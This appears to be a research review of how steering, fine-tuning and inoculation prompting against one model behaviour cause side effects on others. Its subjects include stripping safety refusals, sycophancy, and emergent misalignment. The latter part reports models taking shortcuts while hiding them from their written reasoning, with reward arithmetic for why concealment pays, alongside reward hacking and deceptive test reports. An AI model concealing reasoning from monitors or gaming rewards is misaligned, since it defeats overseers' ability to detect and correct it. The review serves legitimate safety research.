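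| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

The cybersecurity change removed 91% of the refusals it targeted. It also removed about a third of safety refusals, but hardly affected refusals for bias, toxicity or privacy. The safety change removed only 61% of the refusals it targeted, yet it also removed 85% of cybersecurity refusals and more than half of those for bias, medical and legal advice, and privacy. Safety refusals were therefore harder to remove without affecting other categories.

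Qwen 2.5 showed a similar difference. The cybersecurity change cut cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 10% but safety refusals only from 98% to 91%. The safety change cut safety refusals from 98% to 18%, cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 13%, and bias refusals from 100% to 62%. This comparison is less clean than the one on Mistral because the researchers allowed the safety change to alter more of the model.

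### Broad and nested categories

The safety category was also much broader than cybersecurity, which could explain the difference even if the two categories don't share a refusal mechanism. The cybersecurity examples and test requests came from one benchmark, so the model could learn to comply with a narrow type of request. The safety examples came from four benchmarks, and training a model to comply with such varied requests may weaken refusal more generally.

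Cybersecurity may also be partly nested inside safety. Relaxing safety refusals would then relax cybersecurity refusals too, while relaxing cybersecurity refusals would affect only some safety refusals. The results for Qwen fit this pattern closely. To the extent that the categories are nested, losing cybersecurity refusals is part of the intended change rather than a side effect.

Nesting explains the loss of bias refusals less well, because the bias test used questions about religion, which don't obviously belong to a general safety category. Toxicity seems closer to safety, but toxicity refusals barely changed on Mistral. A general weakening of refusal fits the Qwen results better than the Mistral results. On Qwen, the safety change also cut false refusals of harmless requests from 51.5% to 10.5%. On Mistral, false refusals fell only from 42% to 34.5%, even though bias refusals fell further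 than on Qwen.

Mushtaq and colleagues also measured how similarly Mistral represented the categories before they changed it. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the safety examples, and the safety direction overlapped broadly with all the other categories. These overlaps roughly match the damage, and the researchers report a noticeable correlation. But they changed refusals in only two categories, and the broad overlap doesn't explain why toxicity refusals survived the safety change. A broad category might also overlap with more categories simply because it contains more kinds of request. A stronger test would compare the safety change with one that used equally varied examples from a narrow category, such as weapons.

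Including refusals from the other categories in training restored some of the lost refusals, as the last column of the table shows. On Mistral, cybersecurity refusals returned to their original level while safety refusals rose by only four percentage points, so the two kinds of refusal are at least partly separable. Mistral's bias refusals recovered only from 39.5% to 56.5%. On Qwen, cybersecurity refusals recovered to 55% and bias refusals to 70%, both well below their original levels.

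A second training method preserved more refusals in the other categories. On Mistral, it cut safety refusals to 28% and left every other category no more than three points below its original level. Cybersecurity refusals rose from 67% to 99%, so the additional examples must have taught the model new refusals as well as protecting old ones. This shows that a model can have different refusal rates in different categories after training, but not that it originally used separate mechanisms to refuse them.

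### Controlling categories separately

Political refusals don't completely share a mechanism with harm refusals. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals on politically sensitive topics, while the model still refused harmful requests on a standard safety test. Political sensitivity isn't the same as harm, so this may be another case of separating harm refusals from another kind of refusal.

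*Refusal Steering* also reports that its steering vector is spread over many dimensions, with the ten largest accounting for 1.9% of its total magnitude. This shows that refusal doesn't depend on a few individual coordinates. The paper treats it as evidence against a single refusal direction, but a single direction can have nonzero values in every dimension.

Researchers have also tried to control harm categories separately by steering toward safe answers. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, computed a separate vector for each category. On Llama 3 8B, the vectors reduced the share of unsafe answers in three categories to zero, from starting rates of 80% to 92.5%, but the answers' coherence scores fell by 33% to 41%. These figures come from using each vector on its own category, so they don't show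 whether a vector would affect answers in other categories. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, also use category-specific vectors and aim to keep answers on topic without forcing a refusal.

Developers may be able to make refusals of different harm categories more separable when they first train a model to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova describe earlier work in which researchers trained a model to mark each refusal with a token for its category. The model then had separable directions for the categories, and the researchers used these directions to control several kinds of refusal.

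## Side effects of steering one behavior on others

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested each category-specific vector only on its own category of harm. To find a vector's side effects, researchers have to steer one behavior and score many others in the same answers.

### From contrasting prompts to a measured side effect

For each behavior, Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one called for the behavior and the other suppressed it. They took the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token, averaged these differences across the pairs, and scaled the result to length 1. The subtraction largely cancels out whatever the two prompts have in common, such as their topic.

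They then steered the model along this direction at five strengths while it answered 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt at each strength. The prompts included vague requests, broken code, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions, so that many different behaviors had a chance to appear. A separate language model scored every answer for 67 behaviors, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The side effect of steering behavior A on behavior B is

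Δ_AB = w_A × m_AB

where m_AB is the average slope of B's score and w_A is the width of the range of strengths. If the strength runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and B's score rises by 5 points per unit of strength, the side effect is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points.

For each behavior, the researchers used the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stayed fluent. They did not equalize how much each steered behavior changed, so a large Δ could mean either that a behavior is hard to remove or that the model tolerated stronger steering.

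### Side effects among 67 behaviors

The 67 behaviors include asking clarifying questions, showing empathy, refusing borderline requests and adding security checks to code. Ong and colleagues tested two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. In each model, 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed the behavior they were meant to change. The researchers steered along those directions and measured the effects on all 67 behaviors, which took about 128,000 answers per model.

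Steering one behavior significantly changed another in 33% of the tested pairs in the smaller Gemma and in about 50% in the other two models. That amounts to 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points in a small control test. The largest effects in the smaller Gemma exceeded one point. For example, steering it to explain its policies more clearly raised its score for initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points.

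A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in these side effects. Directions that made answers more elaborate raised scores for initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and lowered scores for brevity. In answers without steering, the strongest pattern accounted for at most 10% of the variance, so the behaviors varied more independently in ordinary use than under steering. Differences in answer length alone explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

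Around half of the significant side effects came mostly from something other than elaboration. The same was true of the effect on four core safety behaviors in the two Gemma models, though not in Qwen. A developer who corrected for elaboration would therefore still have to check safety separately.

### Behaviors that rarely occur together

In one of the control tests by Ong and colleagues, behaviors that almost never appeared together without steering were about as likely to affect each other under steering as any other pair. When one behavior in such a pair scored high without steering, the other scored low at least 95% of the time. In the smaller Gemma, these pairs made up 13.3% of all pairs of steerable behaviors and 12.8% of those with a significant side effect. The shares were just as close in the other two models.

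Some of these side effects may follow from how the behaviors are defined. An answer can't be both minimal and lavish, so suppressing one behavior will tend to bring out the other, however the model represents them. But co-occurrence also predicted side effects poorly in a second test, which steered 26 behaviors in the smaller Gemma. The similarity between the judge's ratings of two behaviors in unsteered answers explained none of the variation in side effects on behaviors held out from the fit.

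### Why the angle between two directions is a poor measure of overlap

Steering A often affects B differently from how steering B affects A, whereas the two effects should be much the same if overlap between the directions caused them. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. These reversals were stable when the researchers repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, with both signs appearing in both halves for at least 95% of these pairs.

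One plausible explanation is that a thorough answer has more room for caveats, while an answer full of caveats covers less of its topic. The angle between two directions can't capture this asymmetry, because it is the same in either order.

The example below uses invented values to show how the reversal can arise. It assumes that each behavior has a steering direction, which produces the behavior, and a readout direction, which detects it in the activations. Steering behavior A then affects behavior B by roughly the dot product of A's steering direction and B's readout direction.

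| Behavior | Steering direction | Readout direction |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Steering toward thoroughness changes disclosure by (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 1) = 0.5. Steering toward disclosure changes thoroughness by (0 × 1) + (1 × −0.5) = −0.5. The two steering directions are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, and a developer who checked only the cosine would expect no side effects.

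In the real models, the cosine between steering directions explained 19% of the variation in side effects in Qwen, 6% in the smaller Gemma model and 1% in the larger one. Adjusted versions of the cosine explained at most 23%. The best adjustment differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects before knowing which one to use. How close a steering direction was to the refusal direction also didn't predict how much it would increase refusals. A high cosine between two harm categories, such as the 0.92 between refusals of hate speech and of crimes, is therefore weak evidence on its own that steering one will change the other.

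Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better than the plain cosine did by treating the two behaviors in a pair differently, as in the example. They used unsteered answers to learn how activations change between the steered layer and a later one, and how to read each behavior from the later layer. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Among each method's strongest predictions, theirs was right about whether a score would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of cases, and the cosine was right in 66% to 75%, so the cosine contains some information about large effects.

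The size of a side effect depended more on the affected behavior than on the steered one. The affected behavior alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation, and the steered behavior alone explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviors change under almost any steering, so how hard it is to remove one behavior without side effects depends heavily on which others the developer wants to keep.

These figures are based on an AI judge's scores. A second AI judge from another developer largely agreed with the first, but a human rater's ranking of answers met the researchers' standard of agreement on only four of 15 behaviors. The broad patterns are probably more reliable than the result for any one pair.

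### How many side effects are harmful

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) studied side effects that matter more clearly than a change in how often a model gives examples. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less (make fewer unsupported claims) or to show less social bias, and measured how each intervention affected the other behaviors. They used five methods, which differ in how they find the steering direction and in whether they add it or project it out.

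They call the size of the side effects entanglement. In their usage, the word describes a change in behavior and not shared structure inside the model:

E = √( (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² )

Here n is the number of datasets outside the steered area, and y_d and y′_d are the model's scores on dataset d before and after steering. Squaring gives large changes more weight and counts improvements the same as damage. If four scores change by −10, +4, +4 and 0 points, then E = √(132/4), or about 5.7 points. The one harmful change accounts for 100/132, or 76%, of the squared total.

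The real results show the same pattern. Harmful changes accounted for 84% of the sum of the squared changes but occurred in only 515 of the 990 scores. Another 343 scores improved and 132 didn't change. Side effects were therefore only somewhat more likely to be bad than good, but the large ones were mostly bad. These counts leave out political views, where neither direction is clearly harmful.

The next table gives the entanglement in percentage points for some of the affected areas.

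| Affected area | Removing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors, such as flattery | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Removing refusals damaged social behaviors the most, although the two have no obvious connection. Its effect on bias was much smaller, at 2.8 points. Siu and colleagues had taken hate speech and stereotyping out of the refusal data so that it wouldn't overlap with the bias tests, but the side effect on bias remained, and 88% of the squared effect was harmful.

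Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, while the two most effective methods for removing refusals closed more than half of their gap in most cases. Bias steering may have had small side effects because it reduced bias only a little, so the columns don't show which behavior is hardest to remove.

Side effects also varied with the model and the method. Reducing hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Llama, two methods reduced unsupported claims, but one also reduced claims that contradicted a supplied text and the other increased them. Since changing the method can reverse the side effect, the relation between the two categories can't fully explain it. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause but didn't test it.

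### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can affect an otherwise useful answer. A sycophantic model drops a correct answer when a user objects. A developer who wants to remove this behavior must still let the model change its answer when the user supplies evidence, which looks very similar.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave in to pressure and how often they corrected themselves when given evidence. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question. If the answer was right, the user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the answer was wrong, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right one. Before any intervention, three of the models gave in to pressure in 50% to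 74% of cases on average, and Qwen3 did so in 17%. Given evidence, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on pairs of better and worse replies. One version used only examples of resisting pressure, and another added examples of accepting evidence. The table shows the change in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Questions | Giving in, pressure examples only | Accepting evidence, pressure examples only | Giving in, both kinds | Accepting evidence, both kinds |
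|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| True-or-false claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Math problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On true-or-false claims, training only on examples of pressure made the model much worse at accepting evidence. Adding the second kind of example prevented this damage and kept most of the reduction in giving in to pressure. On math problems, adding it also prevented the damage, but the model then gave in more often than it had before training. On obscure facts, there was no trade-off.

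Training on pressure alone made the model give in less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the model also became worse at accepting evidence on at least one of two measures, one presenting the note neutrally and the other presenting it as the user's own claim, though some of these declines were only one or two points. Training on both kinds of example improved at least one measure and worsened another in seven of the 16 combinations. The trade-off is common, but its size depends on the task and the training examples.

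Ma and colleagues' result for sycophancy resembles Tang and Khanna's for deception, where training models to resist pressure also made them ignore harmless instructions. In both studies, the unwanted behavior and a useful one depend on paying attention to what someone else has written. But sycophancy differs from deception, since a model may give in because it has really become less sure. Ma and colleagues' results therefore don't show how suppressing false test reports would affect a coding assistant's repairs.

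### Shared neurons and similar directions

Ma and colleagues looked for the cause of the trade-off inside the models. For both giving in and accepting evidence, they ranked neurons by how much their response to the user's second message shifted the model's preference between the right answer and a wrong one. The top 50 neurons for each behavior overlapped by 38% to 90%, depending on the model and dataset, while two random selections would share less than 0.03%. The steering directions for the two behaviors had average cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84.

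As with the refusal directions, a shared baseline probably inflates both measures. The researchers compared each conversation with one in which the user sent no second message, so some of the overlap may reflect a response to any second message, whatever its content. Using a neutral second message, such as a thank-you, as the baseline would remove that part of the overlap.

Models with more overlap between the two behaviors also weren't consistently harder to steer selectively. On the questions about misconceptions, Gemma 3 had the most shared neurons, 45 of 50, and the highest cosine, but steering separated its two behaviors most often. Qwen3 had the fewest shared neurons, 32 of 50, and was among the hardest to steer selectively. Ma and colleagues write that weaker overlap allows more selective improvement, but this comparison suggests the opposite. However, Qwen3 gave in much less to begin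 with, which left less to improve, and a comparison of only four models isn't enough to establish how overlap affects selective steering.

### Making the two directions orthogonal

If the directions for giving in and for accepting evidence overlap, a developer can project the shared part out of a direction before steering with it. Ma and colleagues did this for both directions and tested 36 combinations of model, steering location and goal on the questions about misconceptions. They called a combination selective if the model gave in no more often than before and accepted evidence more often on both measures. The adjustment raised the number of selective combinations from five to ten.

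In one case, steering the attention heads of Llama 3.2 along the original direction reduced giving in by 11.1 points, but it also reduced acceptance of neutral evidence by 2.7 points and acceptance of evidence in the user's own words by 5.3. The adjusted direction reduced giving in by 13.3 points and raised acceptance of neutral evidence by 1.3, though acceptance of evidence in the user's own words still fell by 2.7.

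These gains are very small in absolute terms. The test had only about 120 questions, and the steps between scores imply that one question changed Llama 3.2's rate of giving in by 2.2 points and its rate of accepting evidence by 1.3 points. The adjusted direction therefore improved the three results by one, three and two questions. In Llama 3.1, the number of selective combinations fell from two to one, and Gemma's best result came without the adjustment. The thoroughness example also shows that steering directions at right angles to each other don't always have separate effects.

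### Steering only when a detector fires

Another option is to keep the same steering direction but apply it only when the unwanted behavior seems likely. Siu and colleagues tested a version that steers only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference direction. It removed refusals as effectively as their strongest steering, with much smaller side effects. It worked less well for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary requests, so the method steered on both.

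Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, built separate detectors for user pressure and for false claims. Each detector reads the user's latest message and returns a number between 0 and 1, which scales the steering:

h′ = h + a_S g_S d_S + a_H g_H d_H

The d terms are the directions against sycophancy (S) and hallucination (H), the a terms are their maximum strengths, and the g terms are the detector readings. When both readings are zero, the model runs unchanged. The steering fades after the first few tokens of the answer.

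Researchers tested two models on 600 conversations about patient records, in which a user insisted on a false fact up to four times with growing force. Without steering, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma accepted the false fact at some point in 570 conversations. Steering made it hold out longer in 551 and give in sooner in 12. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 held out longer in 487 and gave in sooner in 48. On ordinary questions, the detectors fired only about 2% to 4% of the time, and the meaning of the answers barely changed.

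This is good evidence that a detector can protect ordinary answers, but not that it can keep a model responsive to evidence. The user in the 600 conversations was always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a wrong earlier answer into 100 conversations and had the user ask the model to recheck the record. Gemma never denied information in the record, and MedGemma did so twice. But this test was easier than the one Ma and colleagues used, because the record was in the conversation from the start and the user supplied nothing new. The pressure detector also returned about 0.5 on average for these legitimate requests, which suggests that it partly registered correction as pressure.

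The controls for hallucination and sycophancy weren't fully independent either. In Gemma, they relied on mostly different attention heads, with a separation score of 86 out of 100, but when Tripathi and colleagues switched on one control at a time and judged the answers, the score for separate effects was only 50. MedGemma scored 98 and 79 on the same two measures. Using different components at best reduced interference between the controls.

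A detector that reads the user's message can work for sycophancy because the pressure is visible in the message. The message may contain no warning sign of a false test report, since models in DecepEval sometimes deceived users even under routine instructions. To catch those cases, a detector would have to flag the false claim as the model writes it, and the steering would have to stop before the model returned to the code.

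## Fine-tuning experiments on traits that appear in the same answers

A developer can try to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, instead of steering against it afterward. This is hardest when the trait appears in every answer that teaches the wanted skill, because the developer has no example of the skill without the trait.

### The identification problem

Suppose a developer has 1,000 worked solutions to math problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. The developer wants a model that writes in capitals but answers English questions in English. Deleting the Spanish solutions would leave nothing to train on. Ordinary training on all 1,000 makes both traits more likely, because the model has to learn both to predict the solutions well.

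The developer faces an identification problem, meaning the same data fit several goals equally well. Another thousand solutions of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would have both traits too. The developer can't detect the problem from label statistics either. If A is the event that a solution is in Spanish and B is the event that it is in capitals, then P(A), P(B) and P(A and B) all equal 1. The two traits therefore satisfy the definition of independence, and their correlation is undefined (0/0).

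The developer has to add information that the solutions don't contain. The developer could use another model to translate the solutions into English, collect English examples, or block the Spanish direction in the model's activations during training. These methods all require extra data or access to the model's internals.

### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model with a one-sentence system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish." They leave the training questions and answers unchanged, and they remove the prompt when they test the model.

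The researchers tried this on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with two sets of translated solutions to short math problems. In the first set, every solution was in Spanish and in capital letters. In the second, half were in Spanish and half in French. They then tested the model on 100 general chat prompts.

| Training answers | Prompt during training | Answers without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All in Spanish and capitals | None | Spanish, in capitals |
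| All in Spanish and capitals | Asks for Spanish | English, often in capitals |
| All in Spanish and capitals | Asks for capitals | Spanish, almost never in capitals |
| Half Spanish, half French | None | About 60% Spanish, 40% French |
| Half Spanish, half French | Asks for Spanish, on the Spanish half only | French |
| Half Spanish, half French | Asks for French, on the French half only | Spanish |

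In the second set, the two traits appear in separate answers, so a developer could also have prevented the model from learning Spanish by deleting the Spanish half. In the first set, deleting answers could not remove one trait and keep the other, but inoculation still suppressed either trait almost completely.

In the first set, the inoculation prompt that asked for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitalization less well, for reasons that Tan and colleagues call unclear. They didn't see this side effect when they repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller open model. Co-occurrence therefore made selective learning harder in one of the two models, but did not come close to preventing it in either.

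One possible explanation is that the prompt creates a new identification problem. Every solution in the first set came after a request for Spanish, so the data also fit a model that uses capitals only after that request. The French solutions in the second set had no such prompt, and neither did the test questions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained with a request for capitals still answered in Spanish when that request was absent.

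### Why asking for a trait can prevent a model from learning it

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose a single score s determines the probability p that the model answers in Spanish, with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). The training loss on a Spanish answer is −log p, and its slope is

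d(−log p) / ds = −(1 − p)

If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the slope has a size of 0.99, and training pushes the score for Spanish up strongly. If the prompt has already raised that probability to 98%, the size is only 0.02, about a fiftieth as much. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the push toward capitals stays strong.

Results from Qwen fit this account. While training the model on the first set, Tan and colleagues tracked how likely it was to give certain answers without the prompt. When they inoculated against Spanish, capitalized English answers quickly became very likely, and the probability of ordinary Spanish answers soon stopped rising.

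In another test, the researchers first taught Qwen that a persona called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob." worked about as well against Spanish as asking for Spanish directly, even though it doesn't mention a language. "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on capitals. These prompts therefore seem to work by bringing out traits that the model already associates with them, but some associations work better than others.

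Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) point out in a separate paper on inoculation that developers must know the unwanted trait in advance to use the method. They also found that two prompts that elicited sycophancy at similar rates could differ greatly in how well they prevented it. In preliminary tests, longer training sometimes weakened the protection, possibly because the model's interpretation of the prompt changed. A developer of a coding assistant could add a prompt instructing the model to write false test reports, but would have to check that the model responds to it as intended throughout training.

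### A penalty that reached a model's written reasoning

Inoculation separates two traits by naming one of them, but a penalty can fail to separate them if it is applied to the wrong one. Google found this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. In Google's run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

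Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related words appeared in the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common.

At the start, the model disclosed 88.8% of the shortcuts it took, so the two traits usually occurred together. The developer wants to remove the shortcuts but keep the disclosure, which makes any remaining shortcuts easier to catch. If signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose in proportion to the shortcuts themselves, the number of shortcuts had risen by 26% by the end.

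| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about 10%. Related words fell by 61%, so the model probably also used fewer of them when it did mention a shortcut. A monitor that searched for these words would have recorded a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

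A simple model of the reward explains why training might remove the disclosure first. Suppose a solution that passes earns a reward R, a shortcut always passes, and mentioning a shortcut costs a penalty c. An honest attempt passes with probability q. The average rewards are then

- R − c for a shortcut that the model mentions,
- R for a shortcut that it doesn't mention, and
- qR for an honest attempt.

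Let R be the reward for passing, c the penalty for a disclosed shortcut, and q the probability that an honest attempt passes. A model that takes a shortcut and discloses it gains c if it stops disclosing the shortcut, but only c − (1 − q)R if it stops taking it. With R = 1, c = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the gains are 0.5 and 0.1. Hiding the shortcut earns more reward than not taking it, unless honest attempts always pass.

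A penalty that also depends on the solution can reverse this. If a checker catches a silent shortcut with probability d and imposes the same penalty c, the shortcut's average reward is R − dc. Honest work has a higher average reward when dc is greater than (1 − q)R. In this example, the checker must catch more than 80% of silent shortcuts to meet that condition. A larger penalty would lower that threshold.

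Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and the model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced disclosure, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more shortcuts. The quoted comparison covers only how often the model mentioned shortcuts, and training for reward can increase them without such a penalty.

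Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes another accident of this kind, in which a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward during training. The error also affected two other Claude models.

### Emergent misalignment

Traits can also become linked even when they never appear in the same answer. In earlier experiments, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

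Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on incorrect advice in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, but not after training on correct advice. For each subject, they generated about 6,000 user questions with correct and incorrect answers. They scored each fine-tuned model on 44 questions designed to bring out malicious or unethical answers. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

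This is another identification problem. Every piece of bad car advice is also a case of an assistant harming its user, so the narrow trait and the broad one always appear together in the training data. The answers are equally consistent with a model that is wrong about cars and one that is malicious in general. Labeling by subject would put bad car advice and bank robbery in different categories and would not show that the two are linked.

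Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers during training. The model received only a score for each attempt, not a whole answer to copy, but it too became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

### Persona features

To look for this representation, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units on the activations of GPT-4o, and then narrowed the units down:

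1. They ran the 44 questions through the model before and after each fine-tuning and measured how much each unit's average activity had changed.
2. They selected the 1,000 units that had become most active in the misaligned models.
3. They steered the original model along the direction of each of these units and kept the 10 that produced the most misalignment while no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
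4. They steered the misaligned models away from each of the 10 and checked whether their answers improved.

One unit, which they named "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The unit was active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever the subject of the bad advice. The reasoning of misaligned versions of o3-mini sometimes included names for such a persona, such as "bad boy" and "AntiGPT".

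This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar directions would be, because the interventions both increased and decreased misalignment. But the selection favored features that cause broad misalignment when steered. Other mechanisms could also contribute, and steering against these features doesn't fully eliminate misalignment, as Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*.

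### Misalignment as a result of superposition

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a persona. When features share directions in part, fine-tuning that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbors, in proportion to their similarity. In the simplest case, training shifts an activation by a small amount η along the direction f_A of the target feature. The activation along the direction f_B of a harmful feature then changes by

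η (f_A · f_B)

If both directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, the harmful feature gains 30% as much as the target.

Minegishi and colleagues tested this account on five models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders to find features tied to the training data and features tied to harmful behavior. The two sets were closer together when the data caused misalignment than when it didn't, and the pattern held across health, career and legal advice. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features cut misalignment by 34.5%, far more than removing random examples and more than removing the examples an AI judge picked.

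The result shows that distances between features help predict which examples will cause harm, but not that the features are close together because the model lacks room. Bad medical advice and malice have related meanings, so a model might represent them similarly even with room to keep them apart, much as the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia grouped related words. Comparing models of different widths trained on the same data would help separate the two explanations. The filtering also left about two-thirds of the misalignment in place.

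Paulo and colleagues instead selected examples by estimating how much each one contributed to misaligned answers. They compared the weight changes that favored the example with those that favored such answers, then removed a fifth of the data and retrained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the rest. When the training set included all the bad career advice, about 45% of the model's test answers were misaligned.

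| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

All of the examples were bad advice, so a label for bad advice could not have distinguished them. The most influential examples also varied by model. Influence scores from one model were still useful for filtering another model's data, but less useful than that model's own scores. A developer who measures overlap in one model can't assume that the same examples will be the most dangerous for the next one.

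The filtering also weakened the narrow behavior. When the researchers trained only on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad advice on the narrow subject in slightly under 80% of cases, down from about 95%. So part of the difference in broad misalignment came from the model learning the narrow behavior less well. Paulo and colleagues also cite a comparison of several defenses, including penalties for drifting from the original model. None of them both preserved the narrow behavior and fully prevented it from spreading.

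### When a shared cause makes removal easier

Developers rarely want to keep any of the behaviors that emergent misalignment links, so in this case the overlap can help them.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on three datasets that each cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another reward hacking, and the third unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset, possibly because the prompt named only the broad trait.

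The prompt worked with unpopular tastes even though those answers weren't harmful. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treated the answers as signs of bad intent, and that the prompt accounted for this intent, so training was less likely to make the model malicious in general. The prompt's content mattered, not just its presence in the training data. Misalignment from insecure code still occurred with a prompt that described code writing in similar terms to an effective one but didn't mention errors.

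Misalignment that has already spread can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After 200 harmless examples, the model no longer showed misalignment on their test. Even harmless data unrelated to insecure code could restore good behavior. If the model had learned each harmful behavior separately, 200 examples would probably not have corrected all of them.

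The effects of training on good behavior can spread too. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehavior to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, even though they had been trained to give advice rather than to face dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. One explanation is that the broader training changed something that many behaviors share, while the direct training taught the model how to handle one kind of case.

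The repairs may be less complete than they appear in standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, and found misaligned answers under various system prompts. One of these was the inoculation prompt, which asks for malice, so some of the misaligned answers are unsurprising. But Tan and colleagues had also brought back misalignment by telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code, which isn't a request to be malicious.

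O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine bad behavior to an invented token placed in the training prompts. Every test prompt that contained the token increased misalignment. Prompts that negated the original instruction or replaced the token with an English synonym often did too, though the effect varied widely between training runs. In these cases, a related context could still activate the shared mechanism, which is leakage in the sense used for other removal methods.

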